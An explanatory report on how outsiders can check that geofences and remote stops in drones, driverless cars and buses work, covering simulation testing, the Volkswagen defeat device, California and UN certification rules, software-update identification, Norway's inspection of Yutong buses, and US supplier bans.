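*SafePlanner* (2026) describes similar work on cars. The researchers ran 20,635 tests on the planning software in Baidu's Apollo driving system and detected 520 hazardous behaviours, which they traced to 15 root causes. The tests exercised only about 63% of the decision points in the planning code and did not target geofence faults in particular.

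A fault found by one of these searches is strong evidence that a limit doesn't work, at least in that version of the software, because others can repeat the run. A search that finds no faults is much weaker evidence that the limit works. When Liang and colleagues tried their log-reading model on 25 flights with known faults, it missed six. A simulator also leaves out much of the hardware, and field trials can't always test what it omits. Chambers and colleagues left a fault involving satellite noise out of their field tests because they couldn't control the satellites' geometry, and another because it might have crashed the drone.

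Outsiders could do much of this work because the PX4 and ArduPilot code is public. For a closed commercial system, they would need the manufacturer's help or would have to test the finished vehicle without access to its internals.

### Software that detects a test

A trial is a poor guide if the vehicle behaves differently when someone is testing it, as some Volkswagen diesel cars did. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that software in the cars used signs such as steering position, speed and air pressure to detect an official emissions test. The software turned the emissions controls fully on during a test but made them less effective in normal driving, when the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had such software.

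The laboratory tests were accurate, so the cars would have passed again if the tests had been repeated. Researchers at West Virginia University revealed the discrepancy between laboratory and road emissions by measuring the cars' emissions with portable equipment as they drove.

A geofence test could be easier for a vehicle's software to detect, because the vehicle calculates its location all the time and the software would only have to compare that location with a list of known test sites. The software could also look for repeated approaches to the same boundary. A manufacturer could therefore make its vehicles obey a boundary at the test track but ignore it in ordinary use, and no number of successful runs at the track would reveal the difference.

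One countermeasure is to test at a time and place the manufacturer can't predict. After the Volkswagen case, the EPA told manufacturers that it might test any car under conditions typical of ordinary driving. An outsider can often do this alone with a drone, by setting a geofence around an unfamiliar field and flying the drone toward the boundary. A robotaxi company controls its own map, so a regulator would need the power to order a new boundary at short notice. Requesting a trip outside the service area as a passenger tests only whether the booking app refuses.

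Another countermeasure is to test vehicles bought from a shop or picked from a working fleet, since a manufacturer can't easily prepare these specially for the trial. Such tests also provide some evidence that deployed vehicles match the one that was checked. The testers should choose the vehicles themselves, at random, and ideally copy the software before the manufacturer can update it.

The 3/n rule applies to vehicles as well as approaches. If testers check 30 vehicles chosen at random from a large fleet and find nothing wrong, up to about 10% of the fleet could still have different software. A sample of 30 would be enough to detect cheating across the whole fleet, but a manufacturer or state that wanted only a few vehicles to cross the geofence would probably escape notice.

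## Certification: what approvals and declarations rest on

Few outsiders can run their own trials. When an authority has allowed a vehicle to operate, an insurer or city council usually starts by taking that permission as evidence that the vehicle's geofence and remote stop work. The strength of that evidence depends on what the authority examined.

Authorities use three main routes. Under *self-certification*, the manufacturer declares that its vehicle meets the requirements. Under *type approval*, an authority approves a design before sale, after reviewing documents, auditing the manufacturer and testing samples. Under *operational approval*, an authority considers one operator's plan to use a vehicle in a particular place. Permits often combine these routes. California, for example, issues a permit for driverless cars but bases it largely on what the manufacturer certifies.

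### California's "designed to be incapable"

A company needs a deployment permit to run a driverless service in California. The state finalised its current permit rules in April 2026. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires the manufacturer to identify the operational design domain (ODD) and certify that its vehicles are "designed to be incapable" of operating autonomously outside it.

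This is a statement about the car's design and doesn't guarantee that the car will stay in its area. A car designed to stay inside the boundary could still cross it because of a software fault. The same application must also describe how the car reacts outside its ODD, which would be unnecessary if the car could never leave it. An ODD includes weather as well as geography, so a car can leave it without crossing any boundary, for example when fog comes down.

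The rules are looser about individual restrictions, which include geofencing by location or road type. The manufacturer can state that the car is incapable of operating where a restriction applies, state that it can't operate there reliably, or explain how it will safely leave autonomous mode. A geofence may be called "certified" on the basis of any of these statements, so an outsider should ask which one the manufacturer chose.

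The main supporting document is a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe. The manufacturer submits a "comprehensive description" of the case and a description of the evidence, but doesn't have to submit the whole case. The California DMV asks for only the non-proprietary aspects of the system design, so the manufacturer can keep the code that enforces the boundary private. The requirements for remote stops are more specific. The description must give the average and maximum delay between the car and its remote assistant, and explain how the manufacturer tested that operations can tolerate that delay.

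The DMV can consult outside experts and request more information. On its blog Inside Global Tech, the law firm Covington says it expects the DMV to evaluate the substance of each safety case. That would be a large change from federal practice. The national road safety agency, NHTSA, has for years invited manufacturers to publish voluntary safety self-assessments, but it does not approve or comment on them.

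Manufacturers also have to test on public roads. For most cars, an application requires at least 50,000 autonomous miles "throughout the intended operational design domain". Heavy trucks need 500,000 miles with a driver and another 500,000 without one, and up to 400,000 of each can be in other states or countries. Manufacturers of driverless cars must also report collisions, certain braking events, and the times a car was immobilised on the road.

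These figures provide little evidence that a geofence works, because all of the required miles are inside it. A car could complete them without ever being sent towards a street it should not enter. The application doesn't require a count of how many times the car approached or crossed the boundary.

The DMV approves an application if the manufacturer has submitted everything required and has done enough testing to satisfy the department that the risk isn't unreasonable. The procedure doesn't include a test by the DMV. Inside Global Tech points out that the rules don't define "unreasonable risk", so an outsider can't tell from a permit what failure rate the DMV was willing to accept.

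A manufacturer would be taking a great risk if it certified a geofence that didn't exist, because someone must sign each plan and report under penalty of perjury, and the DMV can suspend a permit immediately if the manufacturer misrepresents safety information. But a manufacturer can't report a fault it doesn't know about. The developers of the search-and-rescue system that Chambers and colleagues tested had missed most of its faults, so they could have honestly signed a declaration that it worked. California's certification is therefore good evidence that a limit is present and much weaker evidence that it works.

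Before deployment, the manufacturer must send local authorities a notice listing every public road in their jurisdiction where the cars will operate, along with the days and times. This notice is one of the most useful documents for outsiders. If city officials see a car on an unlisted road and confirm that no person was driving it, they can tell that something is wrong without understanding the software.

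### Drones that warn and drones that stop

In the European Union, the class label on a drone indicates which features its manufacturer has declared. Regulation 2019/945, which the Commission's 2020 regulation amended, sets different requirements for seven classes:

| Class | Weight | Main requirements for boundaries and stopping |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | Under 250 g | A height limit, but no geofencing function |
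| C1 | Under 900 g, or a limit on impact energy | Geo-awareness warnings |
| C2 | Under 4 kg | Geo-awareness warnings |
| C3 | Under 25 kg | Geo-awareness warnings |
| C4 | Under 25 kg | No geofencing function; intended for model aircraft |
| C5 | Under 25 kg | A separate way for the pilot to end the flight |
| C6 | Under 25 kg | An enforced flight volume and a separate way to end the flight |

*Geo-awareness* means the drone can load data about restricted zones and warn its pilot of a possible breach. It must also warn the pilot if its position is too uncertain for the function to work properly. It doesn't have to turn around or prevent takeoff, so a C2 drone that flies into a restricted prison yard still meets the geo-awareness requirement if it warns the pilot.

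Unless it is tethered, a C6 drone must also be able to keep itself within the horizontal and vertical limits of a volume that the operator programs. The pilot must have a way to end the flight that is independent of both the autopilot and the function that enforces the volume. Using it must force the drone down and prevent it from flying sideways under power. This requirement addresses Dill and colleagues' objection to fences that share the autopilot's components. A C5 drone needs a similar way to end the flight but doesn't have to enforce a volume.

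Even a C6 class label shows only that the drone can enforce a volume, not which coordinates the operator entered for a given flight.

These labels rest mainly on the manufacturer's declaration of conformity. Depending on the class and the procedure the manufacturer follows, an independent body may examine the design or quality system. An aviation authority doesn't have to approve each model, but national authorities can check drones once they are on the market.

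The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has also proposed relying on manufacturers' declarations. Its draft Part 108, published in August 2025, would allow routine drone flights beyond the pilot's sight. The manufacturer would declare that the drone meets standards the FAA has accepted, and the FAA would review that declaration instead of requiring traditional aircraft certification. To assess the declaration, an outsider would need to know what tests the standards require and who carried them out, as with California's certification.

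### Type approval for driverless cars

Unlike these declarations, type approval requires an examination by someone other than the manufacturer. The EU already has type approval for driverless vehicles under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). A recent EU amendment confirms that approval authorities, or the technical services that work for them, must assess the driving system against set specifications.

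On 24 June 2026, the United Nations forum for vehicle rules adopted an international regulation for driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes the rules as the first global regulations of their kind.

The type-approval regulation the forum voted on is not yet in force. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the countries in the underlying 1958 agreement six months to object to the draft, provisionally numbered 185. The regulation will take effect unless more than a fifth of them object. No manufacturer can truthfully claim before the end of January 2027 that its car is approved under it.

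The forum also adopted a companion global technical regulation under a separate 1998 agreement. It suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own cars. It takes effect in a country only once that country writes it into national law.

Older vehicle rules might specify a speed, a surface and a maximum stopping distance. In GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a collection of reports from the UN sessions, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group said that the drafts of the new regulation rely more on the manufacturer's safety management system, the safety case and monitoring in use than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. A *safety management system* is the set of procedures by which a company finds, records and corrects risks.

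The authority's work is therefore largely auditing. Under the January 2026 draft of the companion text, the management system is subject to audit, the vehicle must store data, and the manufacturer must report critical and significant occurrences, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. The law firm Shoosmiths, in *UN automated driving regulation a step change for global AV use*, adds that manufacturers must combine simulation, controlled tests and real-world data because no single method is enough.

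This approach makes sense for driving in general, because nobody could write a pass/fail test for every situation on the road, but it makes less sense for geofences and remote stops. An authority could easily require a car to approach a boundary 300 times, from various angles and speeds, and to stop short of it every time. Without a common test like this, two approved cars may have had very different amounts of boundary testing, and the approval certificate alone won't show which had more.

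Regulators are still settling how to interpret the rules. GlobalAutoRegs reports that a UN working party received a revised version of the official guidance at a session in September 2026. One proposal, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, replaced the word "violation" with "failure to meet the ODD conditions" for operation outside the ODD. The new wording suits a car that leaves its ODD because of sudden fog, through no fault in its driving. But it also covers a car that drives through its geofence, and an outsider reading a report in these terms might not be able to tell the two cases apart.

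The FIA, an international federation of motoring organisations, welcomed the rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* but called them a beginning rather than "the definitive validation of this technology".

### Approvals from other countries

Under the 1958 agreement, countries recognise each other's approvals, so a regulator may have to accept a car that a foreign authority has audited. Switzerland asked whether the draft's competence requirements for approval authorities would also apply to authorities that only receive an approval, and the United Kingdom replied that they would apply only to those that grant one. Mutual recognition saves dozens of countries from repeating the same audit, but the receiving country has to trust both the manufacturer and the authority that approved the car.

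UN Regulation 155, on cyber security, matters for geofences because its list of threats includes false satellite-positioning messages, and for remote stops because an intruder might send a stop command. The approval authority first assesses how the manufacturer manages cyber security across the company. Then the authority or its technical service tests a vehicle of the type to check that the protections described in the documents are present. These tests cover a sample of the protections, focusing on the highest risks. The regulation also gives other authorities some chance to intervene.

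Before an authority grants a first approval under Regulation 155, it should share its cyber security information with other approval authorities. Under guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, it should upload the documents to a common database at least 14 days beforehand, and the others then have 14 days to comment. The authority repeats this whenever it changes its assessment methods or criteria. The procedure could expose an unusually lenient authority if the others have enough staff to read the documents in time, but they would be commenting without access to the car.

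### Approval for one operation

A type approval can't establish whether a fence is good enough for a particular site, because a buffer that is adequate beside a ploughed field may be too small beside a school. Operators of higher-risk drone flights in Europe therefore apply for an operational approval, usually using the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA). JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities, developed SORA.

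The operator first defines an *operational volume*, the airspace the drone may use, including some room to recover from problems. The operator then adds a buffer on the ground around it, where the drone could come down if it left that volume. Under SORA, the area beyond the buffer also matters. If many people are there, the drone needs stronger *containment*, meaning better assurance that it won't leave the operational volume.

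Version 2.0 of SORA has two levels of containment. For basic containment, no probable failure of the drone or its supporting systems should take the drone out of the operational volume. The operator supports this claim with an appraisal of the design and installation, including redundancy, ice and electromagnetic interference.

Enhanced containment has three conditions:

- The probability of leaving the operational volume must be below 1 in 10,000 per flight hour.
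- No single failure may take the drone beyond the ground buffer.
- If an error in software or electronics could directly take the drone beyond the buffer, developers must have followed a standard that the authority considers adequate.

The applicant has to back these claims with analysis, test data or both. The later version 2.5 grades containment as low, medium or high, so anyone comparing two approvals should check which version each used.

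Demonstrating the first condition by flying alone would again take about 30,000 hours without a failure, which few drone companies could afford for every new model. EASA has published a *means of compliance* for enhanced containment, which is a method of showing compliance that it is prepared to accept. A common design is to add a flight termination system that is separate from the autopilot, and the applicant can then divide the problem in two:

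exits per hour = autopilot failures per hour × chance that termination fails when needed

Suppose the autopilot heads out of the volume once in 200 hours, and the termination system fails once in 100 activations. The drone would then escape about once in 20,000 hours, which meets the target. Using the 3/n rule for each part, the applicant could support these figures with 600 flight hours without an autopilot failure and 300 successful activations. Most of the activations could be done on the ground.

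The saving depends on the autopilot and the termination system failing independently. If both use the same satellite receiver, one bad position could send the drone out of its volume and also keep the termination system from detecting the exit. The multiplication would then be invalid, and the true rate of exits could be as high as once in 200 hours. The condition about single failures is meant to catch such designs. An outsider can check for this problem without repeating any tests by asking what the two systems share, starting with the power supply and the source of position data.

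The target is also an average, so a fleet that flew a million hours a year could leave its permitted volumes almost 100 times and still meet it. One exit therefore doesn't prove that the approval was wrong, and a given flight may have left its volume despite the approval.

How closely anyone checks the applicant's evidence depends on the risk of the operation. For riskier operations, EASA itself examines the drone's design. For less risky ones, the national authority can accept a declaration from the operator or manufacturer. As a result, a drone that nobody outside the company has studied may have the same approval for "enhanced containment" as one that EASA examined.

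### After the software changes

All three routes share a weakness. The authority examines a design as it was on a certain date, but the manufacturer keeps changing the software, often because it has to. California makes manufacturers certify that they will update the driving system when safety requires it and that they have a process for continually updating its maps. If a customer owns the car, the manufacturer must not let it drive itself until the available updates are installed. Under these rules, a car on the road a year later will almost certainly differ from the one in the application.

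A company that wants to enlarge its geofence in California has to file an amended application with the DMV. The state requires one for seven kinds of change, including operating in a new geographic area, on a new type of road or at different hours, and removing a restriction named in the permit. For most cars, an amendment involves an updated safety case and at least 25,000 miles of testing.

The seven categories on the list do not include software updates as such. If a manufacturer rewrites the code that checks the boundary without moving the boundary, none of them clearly applies. The permit also has no expiry date, so no renewal will prompt the DMV to look again. A reasonable argument for this leniency is that a company that had to drive 25,000 miles before every update would be slow to repair dangerous faults. But the leniency also means that the third claim, that the deployed vehicle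 still matches the one checked, depends almost entirely on the manufacturer.

UN Regulation 156, on software updates, is the main attempt to solve this problem. The manufacturer must have a software update management system, which the authority audits and certifies for up to three years. Before each update, the manufacturer must check whether the change affects anything covered by a type approval. If it does, the manufacturer must go to the authority, which may extend the approval or require a new one.

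The regulation also introduces a software identification number, the RXSWIN, which identifies the software relevant to approval under a particular regulation. The X stands for that regulation's number. When a change to this software requires an extended or new approval, the manufacturer must change the RXSWIN. An inspector can read it through a standard port in the car and compare it with the approval documents. If the manufacturer doesn't store the RXSWIN in the car, it must declare the relevant software versions to the authority instead. Individual regulations can include their own provisions, and UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), on driver assistance, has a section on software identification.

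A matching number doesn't prove that the code is unchanged, because the manufacturer assigns the number rather than calculating it from the code. If the manufacturer decides that an update doesn't affect the approval, the number stays the same. The regulation requires protection against unauthorised changes to the number, which helps against owners and intruders. But a manufacturer could still release different code under the old number, either dishonestly or by misjudging the update's effect on the approval.

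The register behind the RXSWIN is more useful to an investigator than the number itself. The manufacturer must record which software versions belong to each RXSWIN, along with data for checking their integrity. An authority with access to the register could compare the code in a car with the code on file. An outsider who lacks access can establish only that the RXSWIN is correct.

It is also difficult to decide how much a driverless car can change before it needs a new approval. A low threshold would overwhelm authorities with minor changes, while a high one would let many small updates add up to a substantially different car without a new approval. In May 2026, work lists for the UN's automated driving rules, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, still included "system updates and thresholds", the practical implementation of in-service monitoring and a review of mutual recognition.

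In-service monitoring is supposed to catch what the update process misses. If an update damages the geofence, cars should start crossing the boundary, and the manufacturer should notice and report it. This could work better for geofences than for most safety problems, because a company that knows where its cars are can automatically compare every journey with the boundary. Finding every near miss with a cyclist is much harder.

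But the company does the comparing, and the positions it uses come from its own cars and may be wrong or spoofed. Monitoring is also better at detecting failures in limits that vehicles reach often. A fleet might go months without needing a remote stop, so an update could disable the stop command long before anyone tried to use it. Regular drills would reveal the failure, and an authority could require them after every major update.

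Both remedies are also weaker when the limit isn't in the vehicle. If a robotaxi company enforces its service area through its dispatch servers, an employee can change the boundary there without updating any car. The RXSWIN would stay the same and still be correct. For such a fleet, an authority needs to audit the servers and keep a dated copy of the boundary.

California's powers to request information are a partial remedy. If the DMV learns that a car may have operated outside its ODD, it can ask the manufacturer for the time, the coordinates and the version of the driving software. The DMV could then check whether that version existed when it reviewed the safety case. But it has to hear about the incident first, perhaps from a police officer or a member of the public, and the answers still come from the manufacturer.

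## Inspecting a vehicle's hardware and connections

The Chinese bus manufacturer Yutong says in Nahverkehrs-praxis' *Norway stages European ‘Cyberbus-Gate’* that it holds a UN Regulation 156 certificate for its software update system. That certificate doesn't show a bus company what else Yutong could do to a bus through the connection that carries the updates. To find out, someone has to examine the bus and trace where the connection leads.

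In 2025, Ruter, the public transport operator for Oslo and neighbouring Akershus, inspected the hardware and connections of two electric buses. Both have human drivers, so the test provides no evidence about autonomous driving. But a channel that lets a manufacturer disable a bus with a driver uses the same kind of equipment as a remote stop on a driverless one, and an inspector would look for it in the same way.

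### Two buses in a mine

Ruter tested a new Yutong bus and a three-year-old bus from the Dutch manufacturer VDL. The test took place in Sandvika, near Oslo, on 14 August 2025, according to a photograph in Newsday. The site was a disused mine, where the rock blocked mobile networks and other outside signals, so nobody outside could change the buses' software during the test. Bus-News names two specialists who helped, Tor Indstøy of the telecoms company Telenor and Arild Tjomsland of the University of South-Eastern Norway.

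Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* gives the main results of tests on whether the buses' cameras could send pictures to outsiders and whether a manufacturer could stop a bus remotely. The VDL bus couldn't receive over-the-air updates. The Yutong bus could, and its mobile link, which used a Romanian SIM card, reached the control system for the battery and power supply. Ruter concluded that "in theory" the manufacturer could stop the bus or make it unusable. Experts also found vulnerabilities in an update platform that Yutong uses, and the platform's provider has since fixed them.

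The Yutong was easy to isolate because its critical systems had only one external connection, which removing the SIM card cuts. Ruter also began developing a firewall and a way to delay incoming signals, so that its staff can inspect an update before it reaches the bus.

In *Lion Cage*, their slides on the project, Indstøy and Tjomsland are blunter than Ruter. They write that Yutong can remotely change, disable or destroy the bus's software, and that a "kill switch" is possible on this bus but not on the VDL. Ruter's summary says that no camera on either bus is connected to the internet, but the slides show the interior cameras of both buses online, through a partner in Sweden. This discrepancy doesn't affect the finding about the battery, but it is a reason to ask for the testers' own report as well as the operator's summary.

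### What Ruter found and what Yutong denied

Ruter found that the manufacturer had access to the power controls, but did not report that anyone had used this access to stop a bus. Some press coverage missed this distinction. In Fortune's *Tests showing Chinese-made buses can be stopped remotely prompt Norwegian pullback* (2025), the Associated Press wrote that the test "showed the manufacturer could remotely turn them off", before quoting Ruter's more careful wording. electrive's *Cybersecurity gaps in Norwegian Yutong buses?* (2025) quotes a German outlet claiming that 850 buses could be "remotely controlled" and stopped from China. Ruter had said that nobody could operate the buses remotely, and steering a bus from another country is much harder than cutting its power.

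Yutong called remote control "technically impossible". According to Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*, the company said the unit that handles the mobile link has no physical connection to the steering, propulsion or brakes. It also said updates need the operator's approval and affect only comfort, interface and diagnostic functions.

This denial doesn't fully address Ruter's finding, which was about the battery and power supply. Yutong's list leaves these out, and an electric bus can't drive without them. If the mobile link does reach the battery controls, Yutong could be right that the link has no wire to the steering, and Ruter could still be right that Yutong can stop the bus. However, Ruter's summary doesn't include the wiring details or message logs an outsider would need to check its claim. The two companies could settle most of the dispute by sending the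 battery controller a shutdown message over the mobile link in an empty depot and seeing how the bus responds.

Nahverkehrs-praxis, a German trade magazine, argues that Ruter should have compared the Yutong with a modern European bus, which would have had some online functions too. This is a fair objection to any general conclusion about Chinese manufacturers, but not to what the testers found in this bus. Ruter has said that its findings apply to connected vehicles from any country.

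### The inquiries that followed

The Danish transport agency Movia, which organises bus services around Copenhagen, had 469 Chinese-built electric buses, 262 of them from Yutong, according to electrive's *Yutong rejects remote control claims over electric buses in Norway* (2025). Københavns Kommune's *Opdateret faktanotat fra Movia om kinesiske elbusser* (2025), a memo to Copenhagen's finance committee, reported that Movia was reviewing the risk of someone deactivating its buses remotely. Movia then hired the accounting firm EY to assess buses from several Chinese and European manufacturers.

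EY's results came out in September 2026. Bussmagasinet's *Elbussar cybersäkra men risker finns* (2026) reports that EY found real but manageable risks and no evidence that Chinese buses were generally less secure. EY recommended more openness about remote access and updates, quick reporting of security incidents, and a way to disconnect functions, for instance by removing the SIM card.

The Straits Times' *China’s bus giant Yutong wants to win the world over* reports that Yutong has since cited its high marks in EY's review as reassurance. But according to EconoTimes' *Yutong Overseas Bus Sales Rise 22.49% as Buyers Review Security* (2026), EY relied on questionnaires and documents and did not test the buses. A manufacturer can have excellent written procedures for updates and still have a link to its buses' batteries. EY's review is therefore closer to the certification evidence in the previous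 section than to an inspection, and it neither confirms nor refutes what Ruter found.

In November 2025, Britain's Department for Transport said it was working with the National Cyber Security Centre "to understand the technical basis" for the Norwegian and Danish actions (Jolly, 2025, *Investigation into security of Yutong buses made in China*). Two months later, *HUNDREDS of British buses have Chinese 'kill switch'* (Chapman, 2026) presented the switch as a fact, although the two bodies had confirmed only that they were "looking into" the case.

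Singapore's transport authority said in late 2025 that its existing Yutong buses didn't support over-the-air updates. If so, Ruter's result doesn't apply to them, even though Yutong also made the bus Ruter tested. An inspector's finding is about a particular model, year and configuration, and anyone relying on it should check that their own vehicle matches.

### What an inspector can check

In a modern vehicle, outside connections usually pass through a *gateway*, a computer that controls which messages reach the internal networks for the brakes, motor and battery. *Firmware* is the software stored in a component's own memory. The times in this table are rough estimates for one car or bus, and an unfamiliar model could take much longer.

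| What to check | What it can reveal | Access needed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radios, antennas and SIM cards | Routes into and out of the vehicle | The vehicle, with panels removed, and a spectrum analyser | About a day |
| Wiring between gateway and controls | Whether an outside message could reach the brakes, motor or battery | The vehicle and, ideally, its wiring diagrams | Several days |
| Seals on important components | Whether someone has opened a component since the last visit | A short visit and records of the previous one | Minutes |
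| Firmware images | Whether the software matches a reference copy | A way to read the memory, and a trusted copy | Hours to compare; months to analyse |
| Source code | What the software should do | The manufacturer's permission and its build tools | Months |

An owner can do much of this inspection without the manufacturer's help. In the research for *BYD Shark 6* (2026), Fortify Labs, an Australian security company, used its own pickup. It simulated the manufacturer's remote access and examined how someone could abuse it, but did not look for a way to gain that access. A study like this helps establish how much harm a channel could do, but not how easily an intruder could get into it.

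Tracing the wiring is probably the most useful check for a geofence or remote stop. It can show whether a drone's flight termination system shares a power supply with the autopilot, which would undermine the independence that a C6 class label requires. It can also show whether a car's stop command has its own path to the brakes or depends on the main driving computer.

Seals are cheap, and an intact seal is good evidence that no one has secretly swapped parts, provided the inspector recorded its number and condition. But it doesn't rule out software changes, because an over-the-air update leaves every seal intact.

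To compare firmware images, an inspector calculates a short fingerprint, called a hash, of the vehicle's software and of the reference copy. If even one bit differs, the hashes will almost certainly differ. The inspector should read the memory chip directly, since altered software could return a copy of the original instead of its actual contents. A match shows that the software is the same as the reference copy, but not that the reference copy is harmless. Remote attestation allows a similar comparison without visiting the vehicle.

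Source code is easier to understand than firmware, but the code an inspector reads may not match the firmware in the vehicle. Ken Thompson's *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984) showed that a compiler could add a back door to a program whose source code was clean. The inspector therefore needs to build the software with a compiler they trust and check that the result matches the vehicle's firmware. Few manufacturers will allow this unless a regulator or a large customer insists.

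### Searching for hidden channels

Finding one SIM card wired to a vehicle's power controls proves that a remote channel exists, but inspectors cannot rule out another channel even by searching the whole vehicle.

Indstøy and Tjomsland studied Indstøy's own Chinese electric car, a NIO ES8, before they tested the buses. About ten experts took part, using two and a half years of data. They analysed radio signals, intercepted the car's transmissions, tried to break into its systems, and read patents and Chinese message boards. Their list of ways into such a car includes Wi-Fi, the mobile network, Bluetooth, the charging port, the key's radio receiver and the emergency call system. They estimate that a modern car has 200 to 300 computers, and some components from other suppliers update their own software.

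The car sent and received data constantly, even when it seemed to be off. About 70% of the data packets used strong encryption and an unknown protocol, so the team could see where the data went but couldn't read most of it. Those packets could have included a command to disable the car, and the team couldn't have recognised it.

A receiver that only listens is even harder to find, because it gives off very little signal and could be part of a chip with a legitimate purpose, such as reading tyre pressures. Software could also disable a vehicle without a radio message, on a certain date or at a certain place. A trigger based on location would never fire in a mine, where satellite signals don't reach. Inspectors who use a shielded site should therefore also feed the vehicle simulated signals, including false dates and positions, though they can't try every combination.

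Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computation, implies that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will ever take a given action. Proofs about individual programs, like those about PolyCARP, are feasible when the program is short, but not for all the software in a car, which comes from dozens of suppliers.

Instead of searching the whole vehicle, an inspector can sometimes establish a more modest claim about what can reach the battery, motor and brakes. If every connection to them passes through one gateway, a hidden radio elsewhere in the vehicle matters much less, and the inspector can concentrate on the gateway and the few components behind it. This is why Ruter was pleased to find only one route out of the Yutong's critical systems.

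Autonomous vehicles will make this harder. Their cameras and driving computers need to control the brakes and steering, so more components have a route to the brakes and steering. Indstøy and Tjomsland call such systems "impossible to isolate". That may be too strong, because a manufacturer could send every command through one small gateway that inspectors can examine. But the manufacturer would have to design the vehicle that way from the start. A buyer couldn't add a gateway later as easily as Ruter can remove a SIM card.

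### When the law requires the channel

California requires driverless cars to have a remote stop, so an inspector there hopes to find a channel. Finding one strongly suggests that the car has a remote stop, but it is only weak evidence that the stop works. The SIM card may have expired, the gateway may block the command, the operator may have lost the key that authorises it, or the car may drive on streets without mobile coverage. Any of these problems would prevent the stop from working, and most can't be seen by looking at the wiring. To test the stop, the inspector has to send the command and time the car's response, as in the trials described earlier.

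A vehicle can also have a working remote stop that the wrong people can use. On a bus with a driver, Ruter can simply remove the SIM card, since the driver can carry on without the mobile link. Yutong says this doesn't affect normal operation. On a driverless bus, however, removing the card would also disable the remote stop. Ruter's plan to delay incoming signals would be dangerous too if it held up a stop command. At 15 metres per second, a bus travels another 150 metres during a 10-second delay.

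One solution is a firewall that lets stop commands through as soon as it has verified the sender, but holds software updates until the operator has examined them. This could work because a stop command can be very short and always have the same format. An inspector could test the firewall by sending both kinds of message. The firewall wouldn't protect the operator from whoever holds the authority to send a stop.

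### How many vehicles to inspect

Ruter examined one Yutong bus. Examining one bus is a sensible way to check for a design feature, because buses with the same design will share it, but a poor way to find out whether someone has altered only a few vehicles.

Suppose that 20 vehicles in a fleet of 4,000 have an alteration that lets them ignore their geofence, and that an inspector always recognises it. The chance that the first vehicle inspected is unaltered is 3,980/4,000. If it is, the chance for the second is 3,979/3,999, and so on. Multiplying these fractions gives the chance of missing all 20 altered vehicles:

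chance of missing them all = (3,980/4,000) × (3,979/3,999) × (3,978/3,998) × …

The product has one fraction for each inspection and falls to about 5% after 555 inspections. An inspector therefore has to examine about 555 vehicles, or 14% of the fleet, to have a 95% chance of finding at least one altered vehicle. The 3/n rule gives 600, because 20 in 4,000 is 0.5%. The true number is a little lower because the inspector never examines the same vehicle twice.

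Inspecting fewer vehicles greatly lowers the chance of finding an altered one, to about 40% with 100 inspections and about 14% with 30. The number of inspections needed also depends on how many vehicles have been altered. If there are 200, about 58 inspections are enough, but if there is only one, the inspector needs to examine 3,800 vehicles.

If a pair of inspectors needs a day per vehicle, 555 inspections will take them more than two working years. They may finish sooner, since they can stop at the first altered vehicle, which they would reach after about 190 inspections on average. But if they recognise an alteration only half the time, they need to plan for about 1,100 inspections. Inspectors therefore have to choose between examining a few vehicles thoroughly and checking many quickly, for example by comparing firmware fingerprints.

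The calculation also assumes that the inspectors choose at random and that nothing changes before they finish. An operator could send altered vehicles away on the day of the visit, claiming they need repair. If the alteration is in the software, a manufacturer could restore the normal version by radio as soon as it learned which vehicles the inspectors had picked. The inspectors should therefore cut each vehicle's radio links before announcing their choice, or at least before reading its software.

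### Excluding suppliers instead of inspecting

For passenger cars, the United States bans certain technology based on who supplies it, whether or not anyone has found a fault in it. The Commerce Department's rule on connected vehicles, published in January 2025, applies to companies that China or Russia owns, controls or has jurisdiction over.

The rule covers the equipment and software that connect a car to the outside world by radio at frequencies above 450 megahertz, including mobile and Wi-Fi links. It also covers the software of automated driving systems, which would normally include a geofence that runs in the car. The software ban begins with model year 2027 and the ban on connection hardware with model year 2030. Also from model year 2027, manufacturers with such ties may not sell connected cars containing this technology in the United States, even if they build them there.

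The best argument for exclusion is that it doesn't require anyone to find a hidden channel. It also holds up better over time, because an update may make an inspection result out of date but doesn't change which government has power over the supplier. The Commerce Department was worried that China or Russia could compel a company to misuse its legitimate access. Inspectors can't assess that risk by examining a car, because the access looks the same whether or not the company intends to misuse it.

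Excluding certain suppliers does not remove the risk, however, because a permitted supplier can install the same kind of channel, and an intruder can break into it. Ruter and EY concluded that the risks come from remote access and updates in general, not from Chinese vehicles in particular. Exclusion also costs money. Movia estimated in August 2025 that choosing European electric buses over Chinese ones would cost an extra 13 to 26 million Danish kroner a year.

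The American rule has gaps too. It covers only vehicles under 10,001 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes), so it wouldn't apply to the Yutong bus. Its definition of software leaves out firmware, where someone could hide a channel. It also exempts software that the excluded companies supplied before 17 March 2026, as long as they don't maintain or change it afterwards.

Norway is considering combining the two approaches. In August 2026, its government proposed guidance that would limit public purchases of buses from countries without a security agreement with Norway, along with a possible security exemption from its zero-emission rule. Consultation on the proposal runs until 19 November. In *Supplerende tildelingsbrev nr. 10 oppdrag nr.18* (Samferdselsdepartementet, 2026), the transport ministry also told the public roads administration to study technical measures that could reduce the risk from such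 buses. This seems reasonable because Norway already has hundreds of them, which a purchasing rule would not affect.

Even exclusion requires checks. Under the American rule, manufacturers and importers file declarations of compliance and must keep records for ten years. An inspector can check part of a declaration by opening the car and reading the part number on its modem, but finding out who wrote the software is much harder.

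## Tamper-evident records and software attestation

An inspection shows only what was in a vehicle on the day of the visit. To find out which software the vehicle ran or where it went on other days, an outsider needs records that the vehicle produced while the suspected party controlled it. These records are useful only if they are *tamper-evident*, meaning that interference leaves a detectable trace.

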